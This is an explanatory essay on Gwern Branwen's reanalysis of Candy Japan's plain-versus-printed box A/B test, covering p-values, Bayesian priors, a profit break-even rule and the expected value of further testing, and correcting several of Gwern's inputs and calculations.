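# Gwern's analysis of the Candy Japan box test: deciding by expected profit instead of statistical significance

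## The box test and its significance test

Candy Japan is a small company that mails Japanese sweets to subscribers around the world twice a month. Between November 2015 and April 2016 it ran an A/B test, randomly assigning customers a plain or a decorated box to see whether the decorated one would reduce cancellations. Slightly fewer people cancelled with the decorated box, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Candy Japan’s new box A/B test* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen reanalyzed the published figures as a business decision, asking how likely the new box was to pay for itself and whether more testing would be worth its cost. He concluded that the company should keep the plain box and not run another test of the same kind.

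Gwern often does analyses like this, and the *‘decision theory’ directory* on his website also lists an A/B test of the site's readability and a blind tasting of mineral waters. Candy Japan suited him because its founder, who writes as Bemmu, publishes far more about the business than most owners would. *Candy Japan 2017 Year in Review* (Bemmu, 2017) describes how he moved from Finland to Japan in 2011 and started the service when his earlier online projects were drying up. A subscription cost $25 a month for two deliveries, according to the company's report on the first quarter of 2015 (Candy Japan, 2015). The number of subscribers seemed to pass 1,200 that year, but many of them turned out to be fraudsters testing stolen credit cards. By the end of the year the service was back to 750 subscribers and still shrinking (Candy Japan, 2015), so keeping existing subscribers was an obvious thing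 to work on.

### The test

The old box was a dark, unbranded parcel that cost $0.34. The new one had a full-colour illustration on the cover and cost $0.67. In its post on the results, Candy Japan put the difference at around $500 a month, or roughly 10% of its profit. This matches the $495 a month that an extra $0.33 per box adds for 750 subscribers receiving two boxes each. Candy Japan (2016) reported sales of roughly $15,000 a month in 2016, so the extra cost was about 3% of sales.

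The company assigned customers at random to one box or the other. The test began on 28 November 2015 and ran for four months and two weeks, and the results came out on 5 May 2016.

| | Cancelled | Stayed | Total | Share cancelling during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New box | 168 | 271 | 439 | 38.27% |
| Old box | 175 | 267 | 442 | 39.59% |
| Both | 343 | 538 | 881 | 38.93% |

These shares cover the whole test and are not monthly rates, which will matter a good deal once money enters the calculation.

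The company sent 6,458 packages to 1,075 customers during the test, but the two groups contain only 881 people. It left out anyone who cancelled before receiving a first package. This may account for the other 194 if their boxes were already in the mail when they cancelled, but the company did not say so. If so, the exclusion does little harm, because nobody can react to a box they have not seen and the two groups stayed almost equal in size. It would be more worrying if the company had dropped people for a reason related to the box they got.

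### What the p-value measures

If the box made no difference to anybody, the same 343 people would have cancelled whichever box they received, and chance alone would have split them between the group of 439 and the group of 442. On average, random assignment would put about 171 of them in the new-box group. The actual number was 168. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect. Here it is about 0.73, so nearly three in four random assignments would split the 343 at least this unevenly. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

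The company reported a different p-value, 0.80, and credited the calculation to Marek Gibney, the creator of a product-comparison website. Gwern gives the command behind it in a footnote, and the command contains a mistake. It runs Fisher's exact test, which works through the deals just described and needs the number of people in each group who cancelled and the number who stayed. These were 168 and 271 for the new box, and 175 and 267 for the old. The command instead pairs the cancellations with the group totals, 439 and 442, so it counts each cancellation twice. The calculation then uses groups of 607 and 617 people, with cancellation rates of 27.7% and 28.4%, which shrinks the gap between the boxes from 1.3 percentage points to 0.7. Recalculating gives a p-value of 0.80 for the mistaken table and 0.73 for the correct one.

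Gwern's own calculation avoids the error. He used a test of proportions, which compares the two percentages directly and relies on an approximation where Fisher's test counts exactly, and got a p-value of 0.74. He wrote that the company's 0.80 matches this and that the choice between the two tests makes no difference here. He is right about the choice of test, since Fisher's test on the correct table gives a p-value within about 0.01 of his. But the company's figure differs from his because of the error in its table. The result is not statistically significant with either figure. Gwern also suggests that a one-sided test might suit the question better, because the company only cares whether the new box is an improvement. That halves the p-value to 0.37, which is still far above 0.05.

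### Why it does not choose a box

The calculation behind the p-value of 0.74 assumes that the box is useless, so the result is not a 74% chance that the box is useless. That is the easiest way to misread it, but the company avoided the mistake, and its one-sentence explanation of the p-value was correct, as Gwern acknowledges.

A non-significant result does not show that the box had no effect. The 95% confidence interval in Gwern's analysis, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from the new box raising cancellations by 5.3 percentage points to the new box lowering them by 8.0. The test was too small to narrow this range, which includes effects that would matter to the owner. With about 440 people in each group, the measured gap has a standard error of 3.3 points, meaning that chance alone typically shifts it by about that much. For a test of this size to have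 an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 points, such as a fall from 39% to 30%. Gwern thought that even a 5-point change would be surprising for a box, and if the new box had cut cancellations by that much, the test would have had only about a one in three chance of a significant result.

So the test was likely to end in "not significant" whether or not the box worked. Two months before the company published, the American Statistical Association had warned in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that a large p-value is not in itself evidence of no effect, and that business decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value crosses a threshold.

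Even a much larger test would not have settled which box to use, because the p-value does not reflect money. If the printed box had cost $0.34, the same as the plain one, the sensible choice would have been the printed box, since it did slightly better. No plausible improvement could have paid for the printed box if it had cost $5. The cancellations and the p-value are the same in both cases, but the right decision is different. The p-value also leaves out what the owner already knew, such as that people probably cancel a sweets subscription over the price or the sweets more often than over the box.

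In Candy Japan's *Behind the Scenes*, the founder explains that he likes split tests because they stop him from changing things on gut instinct alone. A significance threshold does serve that purpose, since it keeps the company from adopting a new design just because it is pretty. Favouring the old design is a reasonable default when the new one costs more, but the threshold is the same whether the new box costs a cent more or a dollar more.

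### Benefits that the test could not see

Candy Japan did not treat the p-value as decisive either. Its post concluded that there was no clear improvement in retention, but said the company might keep the new box anyway. People who film themselves opening parcels for YouTube might make more appealing videos with it, and the visible brand name would show viewers where to subscribe. Friends who come over to share the sweets would also see the name, and better-looking product photographs on the homepage might persuade more visitors to sign up. The company thought it could not measure the effect of the videos or the friends, because the people they attract would simply turn up at the site. It could in principle test the photographs, but would struggle to take two sets that differed only in the box.

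All three benefits concern people joining, but the test counted only cancellations. Gwern's analysis uses the same data, so it doesn't measure those benefits either.

If $500 was a tenth of monthly profit, the company was making about $5,000 a month, or $6.67 per subscriber. Two printed boxes would lower that to about $6.00. To keep profit at $5,000, these benefits would have to raise the number of subscribers from 750 to around 830, assuming that the box had no effect on cancellations. Because some costs are fixed, an additional subscriber probably earns the company more than the average one, so the real requirement may be lower, but it is still large.

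The little evidence that came later makes the argument from videos look weak and provides almost no evidence about the friends. Candy Japan (2018) described contacting 180 YouTubers and sending out many sample boxes, for about $1,000, without gaining any new subscribers. Bemmu still believed that unboxing videos work on bigger channels, since other companies keep paying for them. The company also hired a professional photographer in 2017, and Bemmu expected the pictures to help a bit but had too few sign-ups to be sure. Neither episode compared one box with another.

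### Deciding by expected value

Gwern's alternative comes from a tradition that began with business problems. He cites Robert Schlaifer's *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* (1959) and *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which Schlaifer wrote with Howard Raiffa. In *The Early Statistical Years*, a conversation with Fienberg (2008), Raiffa recalled that Schlaifer was a classical historian by training who ended up teaching statistics at Harvard Business School. Schlaifer read the standard authorities, decided that they did not address a businessman's main problem, how to act under uncertainty, and worked out his own replacement. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) confirms that Schlaifer reached his ideas independently of that book, a founding text of the same movement.

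The method needs a prior, the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before taking the data into account. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution. Each available action has an expected value, which is the average of its possible results in money, weighted by their posterior probabilities. One then takes the action with the highest expected value.

A crude example with invented assumptions shows the steps. Suppose the owner knows that 39% of customers would cancel over the period with the old box, and considers only two possibilities for the new one: it does nothing, or it cuts the rate to 34%. He gives these prior probabilities of 80% and 20%. Getting 168 cancellations among 439 people is about 5.5 times as probable at a true rate of 39% as at 34%. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds of 4 to 1 by 5.5, giving odds of about 22 to 1 that the box does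 nothing, so the posterior probability that it works is a little over 4%.

Suppose a useless box loses $500 a month and a working one gains $1,000 a month after covering its cost. The expected value of switching is 0.044 × $1,000 − 0.956 × $500, a loss of about $430 a month, so the owner should keep the plain box. If a working box gained $15,000 a month instead, switching would have an expected gain of about $180 a month, and he should switch even though the box very probably does nothing. The decision depends on the size of the possible gains and losses as well as the odds. The same reasoning can be used to estimate the value of collecting more data, by considering how often a new result would change the decision.

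Raiffa describes the general form as four moves. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, or none, and chance determines the result. The decision-maker then acts, and chance reveals the true state of affairs. Candy Japan decides whether to run a test, sees how many people cancel, orders one of the two boxes, and sees the resulting profit.

The standing objection to this approach is that the prior is subjective. Raiffa recalled that his colleagues at Columbia University, where he taught before Harvard, saw subjective probabilities as a step backward that would let psychology into what they thought of as science. The objection has some force here, because in the crude example an owner who started at 50% instead of 20% would have ended at about 15% instead of 4% on the same data. But the owner still has to choose a box, and one who doesn't state a prior will act on some view of what packaging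 can do that nobody can check. Gwern states his prior in numbers, so a reader who disagrees can change them and rerun the calculation.

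## From cancellation rates to a choice of box

Gwern describes what he believes about each box's cancellation rate during the test with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 100%. Two numbers set the shape. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b), and the curve gets narrower as the two numbers grow. The family is convenient because updating takes only addition. A prior of Beta(a, b) becomes a posterior of

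Beta(a + cancelled, b + stayed).

A prior therefore has the same effect as data from imaginary customers, of whom a cancelled and b stayed. Raiffa and Schlaifer introduced priors of this kind and called them conjugate.

*Candy Japan's new box A/B test* starts from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every cancellation rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Adding the test results gives Beta(169, 272) for the new box, with a mean of 38.3%, and Beta(176, 268) for the old one, with a mean of 39.6%. The two curves overlap heavily. Gwern draws many pairs of random rates, one from each curve, and the new box has the lower rate in 65% of the pairs. Miller (2015), in *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing*, gives exact formulas for such comparisons, so simulation isn't strictly necessary here, but the simulated pairs are useful later for working out profits.

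The remaining 35%, the chance that the new box is worse, is close to the one-sided p-value of 0.37. The two calculations give nearly the same result when the prior is flat and the groups are this large. But nobody believes the flat prior, which implies an even chance, before any data, that the two boxes' cancellation rates differ by more than 29 percentage points.

Gwern prefers a much narrower prior, Beta(900, 1407), with a mean of 39%. Under this prior, the chance that the new box reduced cancellations falls to 56%, and the average estimated reduction falls to 0.2 percentage points, compared with the 1.3 observed. The estimate shrinks because the prior is equivalent to 2,307 imaginary customers per box, while the test supplied about 440 real customers per box. The data therefore get 16% of the weight, and 16% of 1.3 is 0.2.

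### A prior narrower than intended

Gwern wanted 95% of the prior to lie within 5 points of 39%. To check the width, he drew 100,000 random values from it and printed their quantiles. The smallest draw was 35.0% and the largest was 43.7%. The middle 95% of Beta(900, 1407) runs from about 37% to 41%, or 2 points either way. Gwern had called a 5-point change surprising, but this prior makes a rate 5 points away from 39% roughly a one-in-a-million event.

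Gwern asked for a prior with 95% of the curve within 5 points of its mean. The standard deviation of a beta distribution is the square root of mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 1). It must be about 2.55 points here, so a + b must be about 365, which gives Beta(142, 223). Redoing the update with this prior gives a 62% chance that the new box reduced cancellations and an average reduction of 0.7 points. More importantly, the wider prior raises the chance of a reduction of at least 2.16 points, Gwern's threshold for the box to pay for itself, from his 7% to about 28%.

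That may overcorrect, because Gwern's remark was about how far a new box could move the cancellation rate, whereas Beta(142, 223) describes his uncertainty about each rate separately. Under two independent priors of that width, the rates have a 95% chance of being within 7 points of each other. If he meant 5 points as the limit on the difference, the matching prior for each rate is about Beta(285, 445), and the chance of reaching 2.16 points is about 20%.

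Independent priors also treat the two rates as unrelated. Learning that 30% of customers cancel with the old box would not change the forecast for the new one, even though both contain the same sweets. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Puzzle of Proportions* that two proportions being compared are almost always related. They prefer to put one prior on the average level of the two proportions and another on the gap between them, measured in log odds. The owner could then be quite unsure about the general cancellation rate but confident that the box barely affects it.

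Their default setting would not suit packaging, because it makes a shift from 39% to 63% only one standard deviation. Representing Gwern's belief would require a prior about nine times narrower. With that width, the chance of reaching 2.16 points is again about 20%, so changing the method matters much less here than changing the width. This fits Dablander and colleagues' reanalysis of 39 medical results, in which the two kinds of prior often gave very different strengths of evidence for "no difference", but their posterior distributions supported very similar conclusions.

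### The profit model

To put a dollar value on reducing cancellations, Gwern estimates what a customer is worth. He divides the company's monthly profit of about $5,000 by the 881 customers in the test and gets about $5.70 per customer per month. If every customer has the same chance of cancelling each month, the average stay is 1 divided by that chance. Gwern uses 39% a month, which gives 2.56 months and a lifetime value of about $14.60. At that rate, the company would have to sign up 881 / 2.56 = 344 new customers every month to stay at 881.

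Gwern illustrates the model with a box that lowers the monthly cancellation rate by 10 percentage points. Each customer's lifetime value rises by $5.04, so with 344 new customers a month the company gains $20,804 a year. The gain would recur for as long as the business lasted, so he converts it to a net present value (NPV), the value today of a stream of future gains or losses, discounted for delay and risk. He treats the gain as a steady income that never ends, discounted at 10% a year, and divides the annual amount by ln(1.10). This multiplies it by about 10.5, so the hypothetical box is worth $218,279. He thinks the discount rate should be at least 10% because a small online shop may well close before it collects the gains.

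For the actual box, he runs every simulated reduction through the same formula and averages the results, which gives an NPV of $4,044. Putting the average reduction into the formula directly gives about $3,300. The first figure is higher because a 3-point fall in cancellations adds more to lifetime value than a 3-point rise takes away.

Gwern compares this gain with the printed box's extra cost of $0.33 per customer per month. With 344 new customers a month staying 2.57 months each, that comes to about $3,500 a year, which has a net present value (NPV) of $36,732. Switching would therefore lose nearly $33,000, so Gwern chooses the plain box. At the estimated effect, the printed box would break even only if its extra cost fell from 33 cents to about 4 cents.

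In an example just before the model, Gwern values a fall in the cancellation rate from 39.09% to 38.47% at $28.70 a month, but the second figure is mistakenly the lower quartile of the old box's estimated rate, not an estimate of the new box's. The estimated reduction of 0.2 percentage points would keep about two of the 881 customers, worth roughly $10 a month. This mistake does not affect the NPV.

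### The break-even rule

Gwern's formula needs the number of new customers and the discount rate, but the choice of box depends on neither. Let m be the monthly profit from a customer with the plain box, k the extra monthly cost of printed boxes, c the monthly cancellation rate and r the reduction that the new box achieves. A customer is worth m / c with the plain box and (m − k) / (c − r) with the printed one. Switching pays when

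(m − k) / (c − r) > m / c.

Multiplying both sides by c(c − r) gives cm − ck > cm − mr, which simplifies to

r / c > k / m.

Switching boxes is profitable only if cancellations fall by a larger percentage than the percentage of profit spent on the box. A bigger business or a longer horizon increases the gain or loss from switching, but doesn't change whether switching is profitable.

On Gwern's inputs, k / m is 0.33 / 5.70, or 5.8%, and 5.8% of a 39% cancellation rate is 2.26 points. This is the break-even reduction, the fall in the cancellation rate at which the new box covers its extra cost. His analysis gives this figure without deriving it, along with a slightly lower one, 2.16. The lower figure comes from solving for the reduction that would raise the NPV of the gain to $36,732, which gives about 2.15. But the $36,732 is based on customers staying 2.57 months whether or not the box works.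 If it does work, they stay longer and the company has to buy more printed boxes, which the rule takes into account. So 2.26 is the better figure given his inputs, though using it only lowers his chance of a profitable switch from 7% to 6%.

### Inputs that conflict with the company's post

Two of those inputs are wrong. Candy Japan's 39% cancellation rate covers the whole four and a half months of the test, but Gwern treats it as a monthly rate and wonders in a footnote why almost half the customers are unhappy enough to leave in their first month. If 39% had left every month, only about 11% of the original customers would have remained at the end, yet 61% of those in the test were still subscribed. The figure of 344 sign-ups a month is also impossible, because it would add up to more than 1,500 new customers over the test, and the company sent packages to only 1,075 people in total, including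 existing subscribers.

The true monthly rate was probably between 10 and 13%. A standard conversion turns a probability p over t months into a constant rate of −ln(1 − p) / t, and that rate into a monthly probability. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* uses it in a model of cancer care. It converts 38.9% over 4.5 months to 10.4% a month, assuming everyone was subscribed from the start. The package count avoids that assumption. At two packages a month, the 6,458 packages cover about 3,229 customer-months, so 343 cancellations give a rate of 10.6% a month. Some packages went to the 194 people the company left out of its two groups. If those people received as many packages on average as everyone else, the rate was about 13%.

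The company's later figures also rule out a cancellation rate of 39% a month. Candy Japan's *Estimating ad-acquired subscriber value* includes a retention curve in which a little over half of subscribers remain after four months and a quarter remain after 11 months. Losing 39% a month would leave fewer than one in 200 by then.

This error makes the estimate of a customer's lifetime value far too low. At a cancellation rate of 10.6% a month, customers stay over nine months on average, so even at $5.70 a month the lifetime value is about $54, nearly four times Gwern's figure. The error affects the comparison of boxes much less. Longer stays make each customer worth more, but they also mean the company needs fewer new customers to keep the same number of subscribers, and these two changes largely cancel out. The rule depends on the percentage fall in cancellations, which changes only modestly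 when the rates are converted to monthly ones.

The other mistake, the number of boxes, matters more. Gwern adds $0.33 a month to the cost of serving each customer, which is the extra cost of one box, but subscribers received two boxes a month. The total extra cost in his model is about $290 a month, well below the $500 in the passage he quotes from the company. The number of boxes shipped also suggests that his total is too low. Candy Japan sent 15,710 boxes in 2016, and an extra $0.33 on each would have come to about $5,200, compared with $3,500 a year in Gwern's model.

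The rule makes it possible to correct this without rebuilding the model. According to the company's post, the extra cost was roughly 10% of profit, so k / m is about 10% however many subscribers there were. To cover that cost, the printed box has to reduce the monthly cancellation rate by about a tenth, for example from 10.6% to 9.5%. Over four and a half months, that would lower the cancellation rate by about 3.1 points. This is less than a tenth of the old box's 39%, which would be nearly 4 points, because some of the customers the printed box keeps in one month cancel in a later one. The observed fall was 1.3 points, or 3.3% of the old box's rate over the test. That corresponds to a fall of about 4% in the monthly rate, less than half the required reduction.

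### Whether the plain box still wins

A wider prior makes a large effect more believable, but the second box increases the effect needed to justify switching. The table includes both corrections. In the last two columns, the company earns $5,000 a month with the plain box, and the printed box costs 10% of that. Expected profit after switching is $4,500 multiplied by the ratio of the old monthly cancellation rate to the new one, averaged over the posterior.

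| Prior for each box's rate over the test | Chance of any reduction | Average reduction over the test | Chance of at least 2.16 points | Chance of covering two boxes a month | Expected change in monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: Beta(1, 1) | 65% | 1.3 points | 40% | 29% | −$270 |
| Gwern's: Beta(900, 1407) | 56% | 0.2 points | 7% | 1% | −$460 |
| Each rate within 5 points of 39%: Beta(142, 223) | 62% | 0.7 points | 28% | 16% | −$380 |
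| Difference within 5 points: Beta(285, 445) | 60% | 0.5 points | 20% | 9% | −$410 |

Gwern's analysis supplies the 65%, the 56%, the 0.2 points and the 7%; the other entries are approximate recalculations.

Switching loses money in every row. With Gwern's own prior, the corrected loss has an NPV of about $58,000, compared with his $33,000. Even with no prior, taking the observed difference as exactly true, switching would lose about $300 a month. The chance that keeping the plain box is a mistake, which matters for deciding whether to test further, depends heavily on the prior but stays below a third.

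The rule assumes that customers are equally likely to cancel in every month, but the company's retention curve flattens over time. Customers who get through the early months tend to stay for a long time, so preventing an early cancellation is worth more than the rule implies. If the box cuts the risk of cancellation by the same percentage at every stage, a rough fit to the two points on the curve lowers the required reduction from 10% to about 8%. The observed fall of about 4% is still too small.

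A more serious doubt concerns the profit per customer, m. The average of $6.67 per subscriber is too low because some costs are fixed. The right value is the profit from keeping a customer for an extra month, which the company did not publish. With the Beta(142, 223) prior, that profit would have to be nearly $25 for the printed box to cover its extra cost of $0.66 a month. This is the whole subscription price, before paying for any sweets or postage. With Gwern's prior, the break-even profit is about $83. With the flat prior, it is only about $14, so an owner with unusually high margins and no prior knowledge of packaging could make a case for the printed box.

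## What more testing would have been worth

Gwern put the chance that the printed box would pay for itself at about 7%. Keeping the plain box was probably right, but a larger test might have shown that it was a mistake, so he asked how much the company should pay for one.

Information has value for a decision only if it could change that decision, which is how Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain the whole method in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*. If the owner would order plain boxes whatever a test showed, the test is worth nothing for this decision, even if the result would be interesting.

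### Perfect information and samples

Let V be the net present value of switching to the printed box after paying for the boxes, so that keeping the plain box is worth 0. With no further information, the owner gets 0 or the expected value of V, whichever is larger. If he could learn V before choosing, he would switch only when V was positive. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from being able to do this:

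EVPI = E[max(0, V)] − max(0, E[V]).

In the earlier crude example, the new box had a 4.4% chance of gaining $1,000 a month and otherwise lost $500. An infallible adviser would change the owner's mind 4.4% of the time and gain him $1,000 a month each time, so the advice is worth an average of $44 a month. This average is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). *Value of Information* (2017) credits the definition to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book and notes that EVPI is an upper limit on what any new data can be worth.

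A real test gives only an estimate. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from seeing n more customers per box before deciding:

EVSI(n) = E[max(0, E[V | new data])] − max(0, E[V]).

The inner expectation is the owner's estimate of V after seeing the new data, and the outer one averages over all the results the test might produce. Subtracting the cost of the sample gives the expected net benefit of sampling, and the best test is the one with the largest net benefit. If the net benefit is negative at every sample size, the company shouldn't test.

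In 2012 Gwern had used a rougher method to value his experiments on himself. Melatonin, a sleep aid, cost him about $10 a year, so learning that it did not work would save him $205 in present value at a 5% discount rate. He took off 10% because his experiment was imperfect, multiplied by the 20% chance that melatonin did not work, and got about $37. A reader objected that he should draw a decision tree. If the experiment was right 95% of the time, a negative result would still leave a 17% chance that melatonin worked. Even at that chance, melatonin would be worth buying if its benefits, when it worked, were worth more than about $58 a year. In that case Gwern would keep taking it whatever the result, so the experiment would be worth nothing. He replied that he hadn't noticed he was assuming he would stop after a negative result.

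Discounting the value of perfect information is an unreliable way to estimate the value of a real experiment, because an experiment that is 90% as good as a perfect one may be worth nothing. The Candy Japan analysis avoids this problem by working out the decision that would follow each possible result.

### Simulating a larger test

*Candy Japan’s new box A/B test* estimates EVSI by simulation:

1. Draw a true cancellation rate for each box from the current posterior.
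2. Simulate n more customers per box who cancel at those rates.
3. Add them to the real customers and update the posterior.
4. Recalculate the expected NPV of switching, which was about −$33,000 before the new data.
5. Record that value if it is now positive. Otherwise record 0, because the company keeps the plain box.

Gwern repeats this 1,000 times and averages the recorded values. He counts the cost of the test as $0.33 for each additional customer who gets a printed box.

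A formula gives nearly the same answer without random error. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace it to Schlaifer and Raiffa's work around 1960. It assumes that the uncertainty is roughly normal, which is reasonable with groups this large. When the current choice is the plain box,

EVSI = k × s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))].

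Here k is the value of reducing the cancellation rate, about $18,000 per percentage point on Gwern's inputs. The test will change the estimated reduction, and s is the standard deviation of that change, while z is the distance from the current estimate to break-even, divided by s. The functions φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

The value of s is the current standard deviation of the reduction, 1.3 points, times the square root of n / (n₀ + n). Li, Jalal and Heath (2025), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*, call n₀ the effective sample size. For Gwern's posterior it is about 2,750 per box, mostly the imaginary customers in his prior. With 5,000 more customers per group (n = 5,000), s is 1.06 points. The current estimate of 0.21 points is 1.94 below the 2.15 at which his simulation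 breaks even, so z is 1.94 / 1.06, or 1.83. This makes the bracket about 0.013 and the value about $250.

| Additional customers per group | Gwern's simulated value | Value from the formula | Cost of printed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $0 | under $1 | $165 |
| 1,000 | $4 | $8 | $330 |
| 2,000 | $34 | $62 | $660 |
| 3,000 | $152 | $131 | $990 |
| 5,000 | $306 | $250 | $1,650 |
| 6,000 | $270 | $297 | $1,980 |
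| 8,000 | $442 | $368 | $2,640 |

The test costs far more than it is worth at every size. Gwern's estimates of its value fall between 5,000 and 6,000 customers, but the true value cannot fall, because the owner can always ignore extra data. The drop is simulation noise. At 5,000 per group, an average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of about $60. At 1,000 per group, the company would switch in only about one run in 400, so the $4 estimate depends on two or three runs.

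### Why small samples are worth almost nothing

Under Gwern's prior, testing fewer than about 50 more customers per group could not justify switching to the printed box. It would look unprofitable even if every customer with the plain box cancelled and nobody with the printed box did. A larger test could justify the switch, but that stays very unlikely until several hundred more customers have been tested.

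This is an example of a general result that Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains it through the range of beliefs for which each option is best. If someone's beliefs are well inside one of these ranges, a small change in belief won't change their choice, so information that changes their beliefs only slightly is worthless. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) adds that if the first small amount of information is worth nothing but all of it together is worth something, returns must increase at some point.

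The result depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer shows that under another natural measure, where the decision-maker gets the most useful information of a given amount, even the first bit has positive value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of learning the complete answer is also a small amount of information, worth a thousandth of the EVPI. But Candy Japan could only collect data from more customers, each of whom would shift the estimate slightly.

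*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, as customers are added, the value of a test starts out flat, then rises at an increasing rate and finally levels off, unless the two options look exactly equal beforehand. Applied to Gwern's posterior, the paper's formula puts the turning point at about 2,500 customers per group, and up to there each additional customer is worth more than the last. A company that runs a small test first to see whether a larger one looks worthwhile is therefore collecting the least valuable part of the data.

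### The box cost missing from the EVPI

Gwern gives the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as $10,773. He correctly explains that in 93% of cases an oracle would only confirm the choice of the plain box, so its value comes entirely from the other 7%. But his code compares 0 with the gain from fewer cancellations and never subtracts the $36,732 cost of the boxes, so in his calculation even a tiny reduction in cancellations justifies switching. His examples omit this cost too. He values a 3-point reduction at $52,000, but only about $16,000 is left after paying for the boxes.

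His other results reveal the error. EVSI never falls as the sample grows, and it approaches EVPI, as *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (2024) notes in a medical setting. Gwern also calculated both quantities as they stood before the company's test, and got $1,002 for a test with a million customers per group and $9,656 for perfect information. A test that large would measure the difference between the boxes to within a fraction of a point, so its value should almost equal the EVPI. The EVSI code does subtract the cost of the boxes.

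With the cost included, perfect information was worth roughly $780 before the company's test and $750 after it. The $1,002 figure is a little high, but an average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of about $120 here. Gwern remarked that the company's test had made perfect information more valuable by making the new box look better. With the correction, the test made it less valuable, because the reduction in uncertainty slightly outweighed the small shift in the estimate towards the new box.

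The error made further testing look more promising than it was, so correcting it strengthens Gwern's conclusion. He had searched by computer for the sample size with the highest net benefit, and the search ended at about 1.5 customers per group with a loss of 49 cents. This result alone is weak evidence, because such a search can stop at a small sample size and miss a higher net benefit at a larger one. The corrected EVPI rules that out. Printing more than about 2,300 boxes would cost over $750, more than any test could be worth. Smaller tests are worth at most about $80.

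A test planned the conventional way would also have cost more than its result was worth. Gwern calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 39% to 36.74% would require 7,230 customers per group. The printed boxes would cost about $2,400, three times the value of knowing the answer for certain. Such a power calculation uses the size of the effect and the noise in the data, but not the price of the sample or the money at stake.

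Azevedo and Mao's paper shows how far a power calculation can be from the most profitable test size. Its example is an invented firm with 1,000 business units that is considering an idea it expects to lower revenue. A power calculation calls for testing the idea in about 890 units. If testing in all 1,000 would cost 1% of revenue, the most profitable number of units to test is 110, with an expected gain of 0.16% of revenue, while testing in 890 loses about 0.5%. They caution that a power calculation can also give too small a test.

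Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, partly defend the power calculation. They show that it can give the same sample size that a Bayesian would choose after assigning a loss to each of the two kinds of wrong decision and looking for the smallest test that reaches a target level of expected utility. But someone still has to choose the target, and their calculation doesn't include whether reaching it is worth the price of the sample. For Candy Japan, the sample would have cost more than reaching the target was worth.

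### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Gwern then asks whether the company should have run its test. He argues that an experiment is worth running only when the probability that a change is profitable falls within a fairly narrow range. The company should simply make a change that is very likely to be profitable and drop one that is very unlikely to be. He calls testing in either case "sampling to a foregone conclusion", because the decision will be the same whatever the result.

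Gwern puts packaging in the second category. His simulation estimates the value of a test before it is run as $0 with 442 customers per group, roughly the size the company used, and $25 with 1,000. Even a test with 20,000 per group would be worth only $634, and the boxes would cost $6,600. He concludes that the original test was not worth running.

The value of more testing depends on whether the whole planned sample could change the decision. Gwern goes too far when he asks why anyone would collect data if the first observation could not change it. The first customer alone almost never changes a decision, so by that standard hardly any test would be worth running.

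Gwern lists several things that could make a test worthwhile, including cheaper boxes, a more optimistic prior and a larger customer base. A larger company applies the answer to more customers, but the test costs the same. On Gwern's inputs, the most efficient test is worth about 5 cents per printed box but costs 33 cents per box. A company with about seven times as many customers could break even on a test of 5,000 per group.

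### When testing would have paid

These results depend on a prior much narrower than the one Gwern described, and on the wrong monthly cancellation rate and number of boxes. Correcting these errors did not change the choice of box, but it can change the value of a test by a factor of hundreds. That value comes entirely from the unlikely cases where the printed box is profitable, and a narrow prior gives those cases almost no probability.

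The table uses the formula above to estimate the value of 1,000 more customers per group. With the corrected inputs, the break-even reduction is 3.1 points and each point is worth about $22,000. Each customer in the printed-box group adds about $2 to the cost of the test, not $0.33, because customers received an average of six packages each during the original test.

| Prior for each box's rate over the test | Value with Gwern's inputs (boxes cost $330) | Value with corrected inputs (boxes cost about $2,000) |
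|---|---|---|
| Gwern's: Beta(900, 1407) | $8 | under $1 |
| Difference within 5 points: Beta(285, 445) | $1,400 | $340 |
| Each rate within 5 points of 39%: Beta(142, 223) | $4,000 | $1,800 |
| Flat: Beta(1, 1) | $13,000 | $9,300 |

If Gwern had used the prior he described and changed nothing else, he would have recommended more testing. With Beta(142, 223), testing 2,000 more customers per group would be worth about $5,300, and the boxes would cost $660. Even with Beta(285, 445), a narrower prior that is another reading of his description, the same test would be worth about $2,300. He found that no further test would be worth its cost because he coded the wrong prior by mistake.

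The corrected inputs remove most of this advantage. With Beta(142, 223), a test of 1,000 per group is worth slightly less than it costs, and other sizes roughly break even at best. The company would also need well over a year to find 2,000 people for a second test, even if it included all the existing subscribers. With 750 subscribers and 10.6% cancelling each month, it needed about 80 new customers a month to stay the same size. At Gwern's 10% discount rate, the delay would reduce the $1,800 to about $1,500. His advice not to continue was therefore reasonable, although the margin was much smaller than in his analysis.

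Gwern's verdict that the original test wasn't worth running is less secure, because it depends on the prior. With corrected inputs and a Beta(142, 223) prior, a test with 440 customers per group was worth about $3,600 beforehand and the printed boxes cost about $900, so the company was right to run it. With a Beta(285, 445) prior, the same test was worth only about $310, so Gwern was right. His remark that a 5-point change would be surprising is too vague to settle the question, since both priors are fair readings of it.

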